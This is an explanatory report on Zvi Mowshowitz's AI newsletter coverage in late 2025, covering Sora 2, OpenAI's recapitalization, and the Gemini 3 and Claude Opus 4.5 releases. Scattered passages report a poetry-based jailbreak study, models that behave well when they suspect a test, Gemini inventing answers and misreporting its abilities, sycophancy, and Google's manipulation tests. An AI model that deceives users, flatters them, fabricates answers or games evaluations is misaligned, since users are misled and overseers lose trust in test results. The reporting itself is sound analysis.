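# Zvi Mowshowitz's AI coverage, October to December 2025

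## The newsletter and the events of the quarter

Zvi Mowshowitz is a writer in New York who publishes *Don't Worry About the Vase*, a free newsletter mainly about artificial intelligence (AI). Each Thursday he posts a long numbered roundup of the week's AI news, and on most other weekdays he posts a piece on a single subject. In the last quarter of 2025, OpenAI released the video generator Sora 2 and finished turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, Google released Gemini 3 Pro, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. A public statement called for a halt to building superintelligence, and the White House and some members of Congress tried to keep American states from regulating AI. Mowshowitz wrote about each of these events as it happened, at length and with strong opinions.

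### The newsletter and its readers

On the newsletter's information page, Mowshowitz promises about five posts a week, including the roundup, all free. He publishes mainly on Substack and also posts to WordPress and LessWrong, a forum where many people who worry about AI risk read and argue. He also writes about housing, education, fertility and games, and during these months he published roundups on crime and energy permits.

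Mowshowitz publishes an unusual amount. *LessWrong posts by zvi*, a podcast feed of narrated versions, held 442 episodes by early November 2025. The final part of the October 9 roundup begins an hour and 45 minutes into the recording. The following week's edition, which he had to split over two days, runs more than two hours and 40 minutes. In his *2025 Year in Review* he conceded that the amount could overwhelm readers and planned to publish fewer words in 2026. He does not seem to have done so, as the notes to The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison* (2026), a podcast interview recorded that August, still describe his output as "five-plus long posts a week".

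The size of the newsletter's readership is harder to establish. Reletter's *Don't Worry About the Vase* page, an entry in a newsletter directory, lists 1,146 issues and "hundreds of paid subscribers" as of 2026. The subscriber figure is a poor guide to the audience because a paid subscription unlocks nothing. Mowshowitz reported that page views stagnated in 2025 after years of strong growth, though he was confident that he was reaching many of the people he most wanted to reach. There is some evidence for this. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, replied publicly to Mowshowitz's account of a Sutton interview. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, called the newsletter "the essential blog" when he introduced *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom, and Why China is Refusing H20s* (2025), but Labenz is a friend, and this was Mowshowitz's tenth appearance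 on the show.

### What he believes

In December 2025 Mowshowitz described himself as a technological optimist who thinks almost all technologies have been good for humanity on net, but he insisted that a few were not and that some past warnings proved right. He uses AI constantly. He says he does not code but now has Claude build browser extensions whenever a website annoys him.

Mowshowitz fears superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. In an October 24 post, he wrote that building it would probably kill everyone, and that nobody should do so until the risk is far lower. He thinks this could happen without a robot uprising. One route he takes seriously is gradual disempowerment, in which people and companies hand AI systems more and more resources and decisions because doing so benefits them, until humans no longer control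 what happens to them.

This is also why he doubts that well-behaved AI would be enough. In the August 2026 interview, the host of The Cognitive Revolution cited a researcher's estimate that the chance of catastrophe had dropped below 5 percent, on the theory that training can make models good. Mowshowitz replied that if there is a 95 percent chance that AI systems will do what their owners mean, and failure would be fatal, then the risk of catastrophe is at least 5 percent. He added that it could be much higher, since obedient superintelligences competing with one another for resources might still leave humans with nothing. The 5 percent minimum follows from his assumptions, but how much to add to it depends on a judgment about competition, which he supports with arguments and no measurements.

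The two attitudes are more compatible than they seem. In *AI #156 Part 2* (2026), Mowshowitz wrote that everyday AI, up to some reasonable level of ability, is probably very good on net, but that sufficiently advanced AI is highly dangerous. He agreed with the journalist Matthew Yglesias that many people are optimistic about AI because they expect little further progress. If that is right, much of his disagreement with critics is about how far AI will advance. Someone who expects AI to level off soon could accept most of what he writes about today's products and reject nearly everything he writes about extinction.

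Mowshowitz is less enthusiastic about regulation than his fears about AI might suggest. He welcomed California's SB 53, an AI safety law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed around the start of the quarter. But he has described his side as a fundamentally libertarian faction that wants the lightest rules able to address existential risk, and in 2026 he opposed laws that would dictate how companies train their models. He prefers to hold developers liable for the results.

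### How a weekly post works

AI #144, published on Thanksgiving Day, November 27, is a good example of the newsletter. Mowshowitz opens by giving thanks "for everything", including new models from OpenAI, xAI, Google and Anthropic, all released within a few weeks. He admits that he has not tried xAI's. After a paragraph on politics and markets, he lists what he is putting off, including an Anthropic paper and a long interview with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI.

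Some thirty headings follow the summary, and most recur from week to week. The first, "Language Models Offer Mundane Utility", covers practical uses of AI, and the second, "Language Models Don't Offer Mundane Utility", covers failures. "Huh, Upgrades" covers product changes and "On Your Marks" covers benchmarks. Later sections cover deepfakes, education, mental health, jobs and investment. The second half covers regulation, computer chips, public argument about AI and the technical problem of keeping advanced systems under control, and the post ends with jokes. *AI #136: A Song and Dance* (2025), from eight weeks earlier, follows much the same order. Since few people will read everything, Mowshowitz bolds his top picks in the table of contents and, in some editions, italicizes the most skippable parts.

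Under each heading, Mowshowitz lists short items. He usually quotes or links to something, often a post on X, and adds a comment of anywhere from one dry sentence to several paragraphs. One item covers jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Researchers had tested 25 leading models and found that carefully chosen poems greatly raised the success rate of such attacks, in some cases to 90 percent. Mowshowitz was not surprised. He reasoned that developers concentrate their defenses on prompts that resemble an ordinary conversation with an assistant, so any change of style that keeps the content will weaken those defenses. His explanation is plausible, but he doesn't test it.

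He can be just as brisk with companies he favors. Anthropic had used conversations with Claude to estimate how much AI might raise productivity. Mowshowitz objected that the estimate left out how fast people would adopt the technology and did not properly account for which tasks they choose to bring to Claude. He also thought it would soon look too low, because the models that produced the data were already out of date. He thought the exercise showed a lot of room for productivity to improve, but did little to establish an upper or lower limit on the gain. In *AI #141: Give Us the Money* (2025), he criticized a benchmark that its makers presented as a measure of "value alignment", because it marked models down for answering "I don't know" to controversial questions, which he thought was often the right answer.

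A third item in #144 shows how he argues about the larger stakes. A poster called Vie had put the probability of human extinction from AI at practically zero, having seen no evidence of a jump in intelligence or a new type of architecture, and thinking current models quite well aligned. Mowshowitz replied, correctly, that a lack of evidence justifies a probability near zero only if one can show that the evidence would have turned up by now. He also called extinction the obvious default result of creating minds that are more capable than ours and can be copied freely. But that is the point in dispute, and the item offers little to persuade a reader who doesn't already accept it.

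When a subject is too big for the weekly roundup, he gives it its own post. In the Thanksgiving edition he wrote a few lines about Claude Opus 4.5 and promised two full posts, one on safety the next day and one on abilities the following Monday. He did the same with OpenAI's change of structure in *AI #140: Trying to Hold the Line* (2025). The weekly posts are therefore useful for finding his first reaction to a big event and what else was competing for attention, but they are a poor place to look for his considered view.

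### Limits of the method

Much of his evidence about how people use AI comes from his followers. In #136 he polled readers on which models they used. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a majority for coding, while GPT-5 kept a modest edge for everything else. He called his respondents a "biased sample", which they surely are, since people who follow a daily AI newsletter probably use these tools more than most and quite possibly use different ones. The same caution applies to the reactions he collects after each model release, which come largely from the same circles. They are useful for finding odd behavior that benchmarks miss, but not for estimating how common it is.

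His quotations also need care, because Mowshowitz says he corrects typos, condenses text and moves paragraph breaks, typically without marking the changes. He advises readers to check the original where it matters. He also says that he works too fast to check every fact fully, and that he often corrects posts after publication, so the emailed version may contain mistakes that have been fixed on the web. His paraphrases are riskier than his quotations. Sutton replied publicly that Mowshowitz had misread him too badly for the response to be taken seriously, though he accepted part of the blame for being unclear. Mowshowitz reported the complaint in his next roundup and noted that most commenters had understood the interview as he had. By August 2026 he was running finished drafts through an AI model to catch errors and flag facts for checking, which he said had only recently become worth doing.

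He also takes part in the debates he covers. He was a recommender for the philanthropic Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2024 and 2025, and each year he publishes a guide for donors based on what he learned there. Recommenders advise on which applicants should receive grants, and some of the groups that seek such grants campaign on the questions he writes about. He signed the October statement on superintelligence. He encouraged readers to donate to Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind a state AI safety bill, who was running for Congress. He also works as a consultant, normally at $1,000 an hour. Mowshowitz discloses all of this. Because these interests match his long-held opinions, they may well be a result of those opinions more than a cause, but he is still reporting on friends and opponents.

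### Four terms

A **model card**, or system card, is the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, abilities and risks at release. Developers decide how much to include. In *Claude Opus 4.5: Model Card, Alignment and Safety* (2025), Mowshowitz contrasted Google's brief overview of its tests on Gemini 3 Pro with Anthropic's 150 pages, and complained that both companies described some tests but withheld the results.

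A **safety framework** is a developer's written policy linking dangerous abilities in a model to required precautions. Google has the Frontier Safety Framework, and Anthropic has the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets levels of precaution such as ASL-3 and the next, stricter level, ASL-4. To stay at the lower level, a developer relies on rule-out tests, which are meant to show that the model lacks the ability that would require the higher level.

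**Evaluation awareness** is a model's tendency to suspect that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only because it has recognized a test, the result is weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use. In *AI #156 Part 2*, Mowshowitz quoted Bronson Schoen, who had worked on testing OpenAI's models for scheming, as saying that safety scores that don't account for this problem will by default keep looking better.

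**Preemption** is the use of federal power to override state laws or stop states from making them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a large budget bill a moratorium that would have barred states from enforcing their own AI laws for several years. Supporters tried again in the autumn, through the annual defense bill and then through an executive order.

### The posts of the quarter

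Mowshowitz published thirteen numbered roundups, one each Thursday from #136 on October 2 to #148 on December 25, though the second half of #138 came out a day later. His separate posts were mainly about OpenAI in October and new models in November. In December he divided his time between AI and a series on why young Americans feel poor despite statistics to the contrary. The table omits his posts on other subjects.

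| Weekly post | Main separate posts on AI |
|---|---|
| October 2: #136, "A Song and Dance" | Sora 2 (October 3) |
| October 9: #137, "An OpenAI App for That" | The 2025 State of AI Report (October 10) |
| October 16 and 17: #138, "The People Demand Erotic Sycophants" and "Watch Out for Documents" | OpenAI's legal demands on its critics (October 13); China's export controls on rare earths (October 14) |
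| October 23: #139, "The Overreach Machines" | Whether AI is a bubble (October 20); Andrej Karpathy's interview with Dwarkesh Patel (October 21); the superintelligence statement (October 24) |
| October 30: #140, "Trying to Hold the Line" | Follow-up on the statement (October 27); chatbots and mental health (October 28); chip sales to China (October 29); OpenAI's recapitalization (October 31) |
| November 6: #141, "Give Us the Money" | Sutskever's testimony on the attempt to fire Sam Altman (November 4); Anthropic's promise to preserve old models (November 5) |
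| November 13, 20 and 27: #142, #143 ("Everything, Everywhere, All at Once") and #144 | GPT-5.1; Gemini 3 Pro; Claude Opus 4.5, on safety (November 28) and on abilities (planned for December 1) |
| December 4, 11, 18 and 25: #145 to #148 | GPT-5.2; review of the year (December 31) |

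## OpenAI in October: Sora 2 and the recapitalization

OpenAI released the video generator Sora 2 on September 30, 2025, and finished changing its ownership structure on October 28. Mowshowitz wrote a long post about each. He liked more of what OpenAI did than his tone suggests. He admired the video model and thought the new rules on who controls the company were better than he had expected. But he objected to how OpenAI treated copyright holders and to the social network it built around the model, and his main complaint about the ownership change was the price.

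### The video model

Sora 2 turns a written request into a ten-second video with matching speech and sound. OpenAI said the model obeyed the laws of physics much better than earlier models, which tended to break them to produce what users had asked for. Users could record their face and voice and let friends put them into videos. OpenAI released the model with an invitation-only iPhone app, also called Sora, where people could post their videos and scroll through other people's.

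Mowshowitz's post of October 3 has three parts, and the first is mostly praise. He called the model "quite excellent" but cautioned that the clips on social media were the funniest or most outrageous of many attempts. When he tried the model himself, it did not always follow his instructions, and the content filter rejected his request for a time-lapse of a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure built around a star.

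He was fairly relaxed about deepfakes. Sora did not depict recognizable people without their consent, and he has long argued that demand limits misinformation more than supply does, because people who want to believe something will accept crude evidence for it. He worried more that convincing fakes would let people dismiss real footage, and he noticed that he no longer assumed a video on X was real. His argument about demand does not cover some kinds of misuse, such as the Sora videos of men strangling women that 404 Media later recalled.

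### The copyright policy

Just before the launch, the Wall Street Journal reported that Sora would use copyrighted material unless the owners opted out. OpenAI sent some talent agencies a link for reporting violations, but did not plan to accept a blanket opt-out for all of a studio's or artist's work.

Mowshowitz's concern was with what Sora produced, not with OpenAI training on copyrighted videos, which he assumed every developer does and thought the law might well allow. One user asked in a single sentence for footage of the game *Cyberpunk 2077* with a particular tank and character, and Sora recreated a specific side mission with the right landscape and voices. Other users made clips of *South Park* that looked and sounded like the show. Mowshowitz did not see how a company could make derivative works like these and leave it to the owners to object, one video at a time. He hoped that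 owners would tolerate noncommercial fun, but he wanted the choice to be theirs. He concluded that Sora should use characters only if their owners opted in, or at the very least offer an easy blanket opt-out and try hard to tell owners about it.

The Stanford law professor Mark Lemley was also worried. In CNBC's *AI Sam Altman and the Sora copyright gamble* (2025), he predicted that many of the cartoon videos would infringe copyright and said OpenAI was inviting a lot of lawsuits.

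One commenter Mowshowitz quoted called the policy an opening bid that OpenAI did not expect anyone to accept. The commenter argued that if YouTube had removed copyrighted clips before anyone asked, owners would probably have sued anyway and then demanded more. YouTube's history gives this some support. Scientific American's *Marilyn Monroe in Game of Thrones?* describes how early YouTube was full of infringing material until a lawsuit pushed it to check every upload, and suggests that Sora could mature in the same way. Mowshowitz thought the tactic might suit a startup, but OpenAI was no longer one, and he feared the tactic would turn the public against AI.

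OpenAI backed down on the day his post appeared. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised copyright owners "more granular control over generation of characters" in a blog post that Cartoon Brew reprinted. They would be able to say how Sora could use their characters, "including not at all", as quoted in Gamereactor's *Sam Altman reveals "more granular control" for IP owners*, which described the change as a move to opt-in. Altman also planned to share revenue with owners who took part, according to Free Malaysia Today's *OpenAI to boost content owners' control for Sora AI video app* (2025). The quick retreat is consistent with the original policy being an opening bid, but equally consistent with a simple misjudgment. Altman said OpenAI had discussed the question at length before the launch and was now learning from how people used the product.

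In December, Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters for use in Sora and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The license was to run for three years, and Disney+ would show a selection of the resulting videos, according to Laughing Place's *OpenAI to Shut Down Sora App, Bringing Disney Deal to an End*. Mowshowitz had reported in October that Sora already blocked Disney's characters. The first big company to sign was therefore one that OpenAI had taken care not to provoke, so the deal is not clear evidence that the bid paid off.

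### The feed

The longest part of the post is about the app, which Mowshowitz called "The Big Bright Screen Slop Machine". "Slop" is a common term for low-quality, mass-produced AI content. He tried to watch OpenAI's promotional video for the app but could not finish it. He thought Vibes, a similar feed Meta had announced shortly before, was worse.

He began with television, which he considers the standard example of a moral panic that proved essentially correct. Critics had warned that it would make people violent and passive, crowd out other activities and let advertisers manipulate children. He thinks they were wrong about violence and mostly right about the rest, though he acknowledged that the evidence on passivity is disputed and that he watches a lot of television himself. He then argued that short videos chosen by an algorithm are much worse for people than television, and that AI-made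 videos optimized to hold attention would be even worse.

A poster called Roon questioned both steps. He was not sure that short videos were much worse than being glued to a television, or that AI slop was worse than the human kind. Mowshowitz replied that both claims seemed "very obvious" to him. He conceded that nobody had run a controlled experiment on short video and that its effects could not be measured. His case therefore rests on an analogy and his impression of how people behave, and someone who does not share that impression has little reason to accept his case.

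He was more careful with the principles Altman had set out for the feed. Altman had promised to optimize for long-term satisfaction, so that most users, looking back over six months, would feel that Sora had made their lives better. He said OpenAI would discontinue the service if it could not achieve that. Mowshowitz replied that nobody can train a recommendation system on survey results that arrive six months later, after the product has changed, so companies fall back on short-term measures such as views. He recalled that Elon Musk had once promised to maximize "unregretted user minutes" on Twitter and later dropped the word "unregretted".

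Altman also said that users would be able to tell Sora what they wanted to see. Mowshowitz noted that Sora had a box where users could type what they were in the mood for, and he gave OpenAI credit for it because Facebook, Instagram and TikTok offered nothing as good. However, the instruction seemed to last for only one session, and OpenAI's description mentioned no way to save preferences or see what the algorithm had inferred about a user. Otherwise, OpenAI's list of the signals behind the feed looked much like any other app's. He could not try the box because it seemed to be available only on iPhones and he has an Android phone. Still, the box's existence contradicts an editor's note in the same post that, as far as he could tell, OpenAI was following none of Altman's four principles.

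The other two principles were to encourage people to create videos and to help them reach their long-term goals. He thought OpenAI misjudged people with the first, because they would stop making videos once they realized that only about five others were watching. He cited the analyst Ben Thompson, who uses an old rule of thumb that 90 percent of users consume, 9 percent edit or share and 1 percent create. He doubted that OpenAI knew how to serve long-term goals with a video feed, or would keep trying if it did. OpenAI also promised to favor videos from people a user knew. He believed that promise, but pointed out that Facebook and Instagram had started with friends and moved on to influencers and brands.

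Mowshowitz expected the app to fail like Google+ and Clubhouse, two social networks that faded after a burst of interest, but faster. It did well at first, topping Apple's App Store chart and reaching a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). By January, downloads had fallen 45 percent, and on March 24, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was giving up on Sora. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reported that the app and website would close on April 26 and the version sold to outside developers on September 24. The Disney deal also ended, before any money had changed hands or users could make videos with the licensed characters.

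His early forecast for the app was right. Sora lost its audience too soon to provide much evidence for or against his warning that the feed would harm its users. Altman's six-month promise does not seem to have influenced the decision to close Sora. An OpenAI spokesperson told Engadget that demand for computing power was growing and that the Sora team would work on simulations for robotics. Altman, quoted in Boing Boing's *OpenAI pulls plug on Sora after realizing it built a money incinerator*, similarly said that OpenAI needed to concentrate its computing power on automated researchers and companies. The closure also took away the video generator, the half of the product that Mowshowitz would have been glad to see make money.

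### What changed in the recapitalization

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, with a cap on investors' returns. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* put the cap at 100 times the original value of their holdings, with any profit beyond that going to the nonprofit.

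OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight altogether. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024, and OpenAI changed the plan after she and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, pressed it to. On October 28, 2025, the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and the limits on returns ended.

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the new company, a stake worth about $130 billion at the time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft holds roughly 27 percent, which Fortune (2025) valued at about $135 billion, and current and former employees and other investors own the remaining 47 percent. The foundation also has a warrant, a right to buy shares later at a set price. It pays out only if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.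 OpenAI promises "significant additional equity" in that case, but gives no formula.

### How much the nonprofit lost

In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, published on October 31, Mowshowitz argued that the recapitalization was a terrible trade for the nonprofit. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had once written that if the company succeeded, "all but a fraction" of the value would be returned to the world. The columnist Matt Levine had estimated that investors' returns would stop at about $272 billion in total, with the rest going to the nonprofit. OpenAI was reportedly considering a stock listing at $1 trillion, and Mowshowitz reasoned that most of the money it might make lies in futures where its profits exceed even that. He concluded that the nonprofit had owned most of the company's future profits and had given them up for a share of about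 a quarter. He put the loss at more than $250 billion, and plausibly more than $500 billion.

Mowshowitz left the full calculation to others, but his figures are enough for a rough one. If investors would have taken the first $272 billion under the old rules and the nonprofit the rest, the result depends on how much OpenAI turns out to be worth.

| Eventual value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's share, old rules | Nonprofit's share at 26 percent | Change |
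|---|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | $28 billion | $78 billion | +$50 billion |
| $500 billion | $228 billion | $130 billion | −$98 billion |
| $1 trillion | $728 billion | $260 billion | −$468 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1,728 billion | $520 billion | −$1,208 billion |

If OpenAI ends up worth less than about $368 billion, the nonprofit gains from the exchange. At the $500 billion valuation of October 2025, it loses about $98 billion, far short of his minimum of $250 billion. The loss reaches that minimum only under his premise that OpenAI is a bet on extreme success. For example, if OpenAI has a one-in-four chance of being worth $2 trillion and is otherwise worth nothing, its average value is still $500 billion, but the nonprofit's old claim is worth $432 billion on average and its new stake $130 billion, a loss of $302 billion.

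His range is therefore defensible, but it is sensitive to the inputs. He thought Levine's figure was too low and noted that OpenAI had raised more money since, and both points reduce what the nonprofit used to own. The table also omits the warrant, which would return something in the very best outcomes, where the loss is largest. Mowshowitz gave it no weight because he did not expect OpenAI to honor it. He also corrected the post and apologized, because he had thought the $500 billion valuation excluded the nonprofit's interest when it was included. The opening still gives the company's value as "well over $500 billion" with that interest counted.

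A second calculation, about Microsoft, is weaker. Microsoft's stake had been 32.5 percent before recent funding rounds. Mowshowitz assumed that this figure left out the nonprofit, so giving the nonprofit 26 percent should have reduced Microsoft's stake to about 24 percent. Since Microsoft ended up with 27, he suspected that it had insisted on owning more than the nonprofit and had received extra shares. But the announcement he quoted says only that the 32.5 percent left out the recent funding, not that it left out the nonprofit. If new investors had bought about 17 percent of the company in those rounds, that alone would explain the drop to 27. Mowshowitz did say he had no inside knowledge.

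### OpenAI's defense

OpenAI mainly argued that the nonprofit had exchanged a distant claim for a large asset it could use now. In *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), board chair Bret Taylor wrote that the foundation now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". This is a real advantage, since the old arrangement would have paid the nonprofit little until investors had made enormous profits. Taylor announced an initial commitment of $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", meaning technical work to protect society from AI's risks. Mowshowitz agreed that this was a substantial sum if the foundation spent it soon. But he thought that health research, though worthwhile, did little for the mission of making AGI go well, and that "resilience" could mean almost anything.

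OpenAI also said, as it had in a September statement, that it needed the change to raise capital. A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's post agreed, arguing that if OpenAI could not become a normal company, investors would stay away and the whole company would be worth less than the 26 percent stake. Mowshowitz accepted that future investors might refuse a limit on their returns, but he saw no reason to lift the limit for people who had already invested. Some of them could in theory have asked for their money back, but they had invested when OpenAI was worth less than $200 billion and were unlikely to want a refund when it was worth $500 billion.

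That is a good answer about most earlier investors, but a less convincing one about Microsoft. He said Microsoft had received its gains "in exchange for nothing", but later in the same post he listed what it gave up, including potential objections to the conversion and its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. He concluded that both sides had got things they wanted.

The word "theft" is also open to challenge. OpenAI's board approved the terms unanimously. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity. Attorney General Jennings hired an independent financial adviser, Moelis & Company, and did not object. California's approval is weaker evidence that the price was fair, because Attorney General Bonta relied expressly on information from OpenAI, including its assurance that the deal was fair or reasonable to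 the nonprofit (California Attorney General, *Memorandum of Understanding*, 2025).

A coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits had asked the attorneys general to go further and make OpenAI transfer its assets to an independent charity, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Their model was Blue Cross of California, which gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations after it moved assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s.

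### How much control it kept

Mowshowitz was "reasonably happy" with the rules on control, and he thought they would matter more than the money if they lasted and the nonprofit foundation used them well. The foundation holds a special class of shares that gives it sole power to appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell material assets or create most new kinds of voting stock. On safety and security questions, directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

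The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings. California must receive 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to a change of control or mission, and may hire experts at the foundation's expense to review the change.

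His summary of the California memorandum is mostly accurate, but it includes two claims that are not in the document: that the committee can stop a release without formal justification, and that it may not consider competitive pressure or market timing. The memorandum bars directors and committee members from weighing "any other interest" in safety decisions, which seems to cover competition and timing.

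He was much less sure that anyone would use these powers. Every foundation director except Kolter initially also sat on the company's board, and only one more has to leave it within a year. The foundation's board may decide to give up its special shares, and Mowshowitz asked what would happen if Altman wanted that. He would have liked the foundation to have direct power to hire and fire the chief executive. The Midas Project, a watchdog group he quoted, said OpenAI could define "safety and security issues" so narrowly that the special duty would rarely apply. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did fire Altman in November 2023, but he was back within days, which suggests that a legal power to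 remove people may have little effect if staff and investors refuse to go along.

### The Musk lawsuit

Mowshowitz called Elon Musk's lawsuit the last major obstacle to the deal, but expected the deal to survive it. Musk, a co-founder, had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years and accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business without his knowledge. He wanted the court to remove both men, dismantle the for-profit company and return up to $150 billion to the nonprofit, according to Michigan Public (2026).

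The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. On May 18, 2026, a jury of nine took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk called it a "calendar technicality" in a post quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026) and pledged to appeal. His lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but the judge suggested it would be difficult, according to Fortune (2026).

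The jury never reached the question of whether OpenAI had broken its promises. Musk had three years to sue, and the two sides disagreed about when that period began. OpenAI pointed to the creation of the for-profit in 2019. Musk argued that the breach was complete, or at least visible to him, only when a Microsoft investment in 2023 removed the limits on profits, according to the Daily Journal. If Musk is right about the date, some of the transfer that Mowshowitz blamed on the 2025 deal took place in 2023. The jury also did not consider whether 26 percent was a fair price. The ruling did remove a major obstacle to a stock listing, as The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* pointed out, and a listing would put a public price on the shares that the nonprofit received.

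## Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 a week later. Mowshowitz wrote two posts about each model, one on safety and one on abilities. He thought both companies were right to release their models. He made Gemini his default despite many complaints about its honesty, but soon switched to Opus, which he called the best model available. He criticized Anthropic most seriously, though, because its tests could no longer clearly show that a new model was too weak to be dangerous.

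Neither model led on everything, as the figures in his posts show.

| Measure | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles with unfamiliar rules) | 31.1% | 37.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions), without search | 37.5% | 30.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with search | 45.8% | 43.2% |
| Vending-Bench 2 (final balance of a simulated business that starts with $500) | $5,478 | $4,967 |
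| Price per million tokens of input and output | $2 and $12 | $5 and $25 |

Both of his posts on Opus also mistakenly give its price as $5 for input and $15 for output, in the passage where he calls price the model's biggest weakness. This understates the output price by 40 percent.

### Gemini's invented answers

Mowshowitz took his verdict on Gemini, "a vast intelligence with no spine", from the model's description of itself. A user had asked it about consciousness and then suggested that it was being sycophantic, and it agreed. In the same conversation, it went from denying that it was conscious to claiming that Google had tortured it in training. Mowshowitz pointed out that a model with no spine will tell users whatever they seem to want to hear, so the rest of the conversation could not be trusted, though the same reasoning applies to the description he borrowed.

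In *Gemini 3: Model Card and Safety Framework Report* (2025), Mowshowitz argued that Gemini was too intent on achieving its training objectives. He said it gave the answer that looked most like a success, even if that meant making something up. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the firm Artificial Analysis, shows this pattern. The test subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. Gemini answered 53 percent of the questions correctly, far more than the previous best of 39 percent. But when it did not know the answer, it made one up 88 percent of the time. It therefore got about 41 percent of all questions wrong, for a net score of about 12. Artificial Analysis reported 13, and rounding can explain the difference.

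All this guessing lowers Gemini's score considerably. When Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, did not get a question right, it gave a wrong answer only 26 percent of the time. A model with Gemini's knowledge and Haiku's 26 percent rate would score about 41. The real gain would be smaller, since a more cautious model would also withhold some guesses that would have been right.

Users reported similar problems. Elicit, which makes research software, found that Gemini answered about 95 percent of its questions about scientific papers correctly, compared with 90 percent for its existing system. But 6 percent of the time Gemini wrongly reported that the answer was not in the paper, a mistake the existing system never made. Another user asked for a transcript of an audio file and got an invented conversation. When he challenged the model, it replied that it could not read audio. Google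 DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists audio among the inputs the model accepts, so that reply may also have been false, unless his app did not pass the file on.

The strangest reports were about Gemini's confusion over the date. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher with early access, could not get it to accept that it was 2025. When he showed it articles and images, it accused him of faking them with AI and pointed out supposed giveaways. He then noticed that he had left its search tool off. Once he turned it on, the model looked up the date and corrected itself. Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, asked Gemini to edit a nonfiction draft. A summary of its reasoning showed that it had treated the draft as a story set in the future, partly on the grounds that GPT-5 did not exist. It returned the edits without mentioning this.

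Gemini's training data ends in January 2025, which explains why the model lacked the current date but not why it disputed it. Blair suspected that Google had trained the model so heavily on tests that it now treated everything as a test. Mowshowitz thought this kind of paranoia could plausibly explain many of its hallucinations. Neither could check, because Google published little about the training.

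Mowshowitz may be right that Gemini flatters people, but his evidence for this is anecdotal, whereas he had measurements to show that it invents answers. He wrote that he had not noticed a problem with flattery himself, but in the same post he complained that the model became an "amoral sycophantic liar" whenever he tried to have a conversation with it. Nathan Labenz, who used it to understand his son's cancer treatment, praised it for telling him when he was wrong. When Anthropic used Petri, its automated auditing tool, to compare several companies' models, Gemini scored well on avoiding sycophancy. Mowshowitz said anyone who had used the model would know that score was incorrect.

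### What Google left out

Mowshowitz did not think Gemini 3 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, but he was angry that Google's safety report made this so hard to judge. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) supports most of his complaint.

Google tested how often Gemini 3 Pro tries to manipulate people and reported that it did so more frequently than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but gave no frequency for either. It also tested whether manipulation works, in a study with 610 participants. Some talked to a chatbot that Google had told to persuade them, and others read flashcards with common arguments. Google published only odds ratios, which were around 3.5 for changes in belief. As Mowshowitz pointed out, such a ratio means little without the baseline. It could mean that the share of people who changed their minds was 1 percent with flashcards and about 3 percent with the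 chatbot, or 50 percent and 78 percent.

He wrongly thought that the comparison group in this study had talked to a chatbot instructed to help them decide, but that was the setup for the test of frequency. His broader objection still holds. Google had given the persuasive chatbot a list of manipulative tactics it could use, so the study cannot separate the effect of those tactics from the effect of ordinary argument.

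Google also drew on an outside laboratory's trial of whether AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, help novices with biological lab work, and called the preliminary results "a useful signal" without disclosing them. The model card gives changes in safety scores relative to Gemini 2.5 Pro, such as 10.4 percent on one test, but no absolute rates, so readers cannot tell how often either model fails.

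Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of Google's 12 hard cybersecurity challenges, up from 6 for its predecessor. Google relied on a newer, harder set to argue that the model was still below the danger level. Mowshowitz overstated his case when he complained that Google was not showing this new test at all. Google's report describes the new challenges in general terms and gives the main result, that Gemini completed none of the 13.

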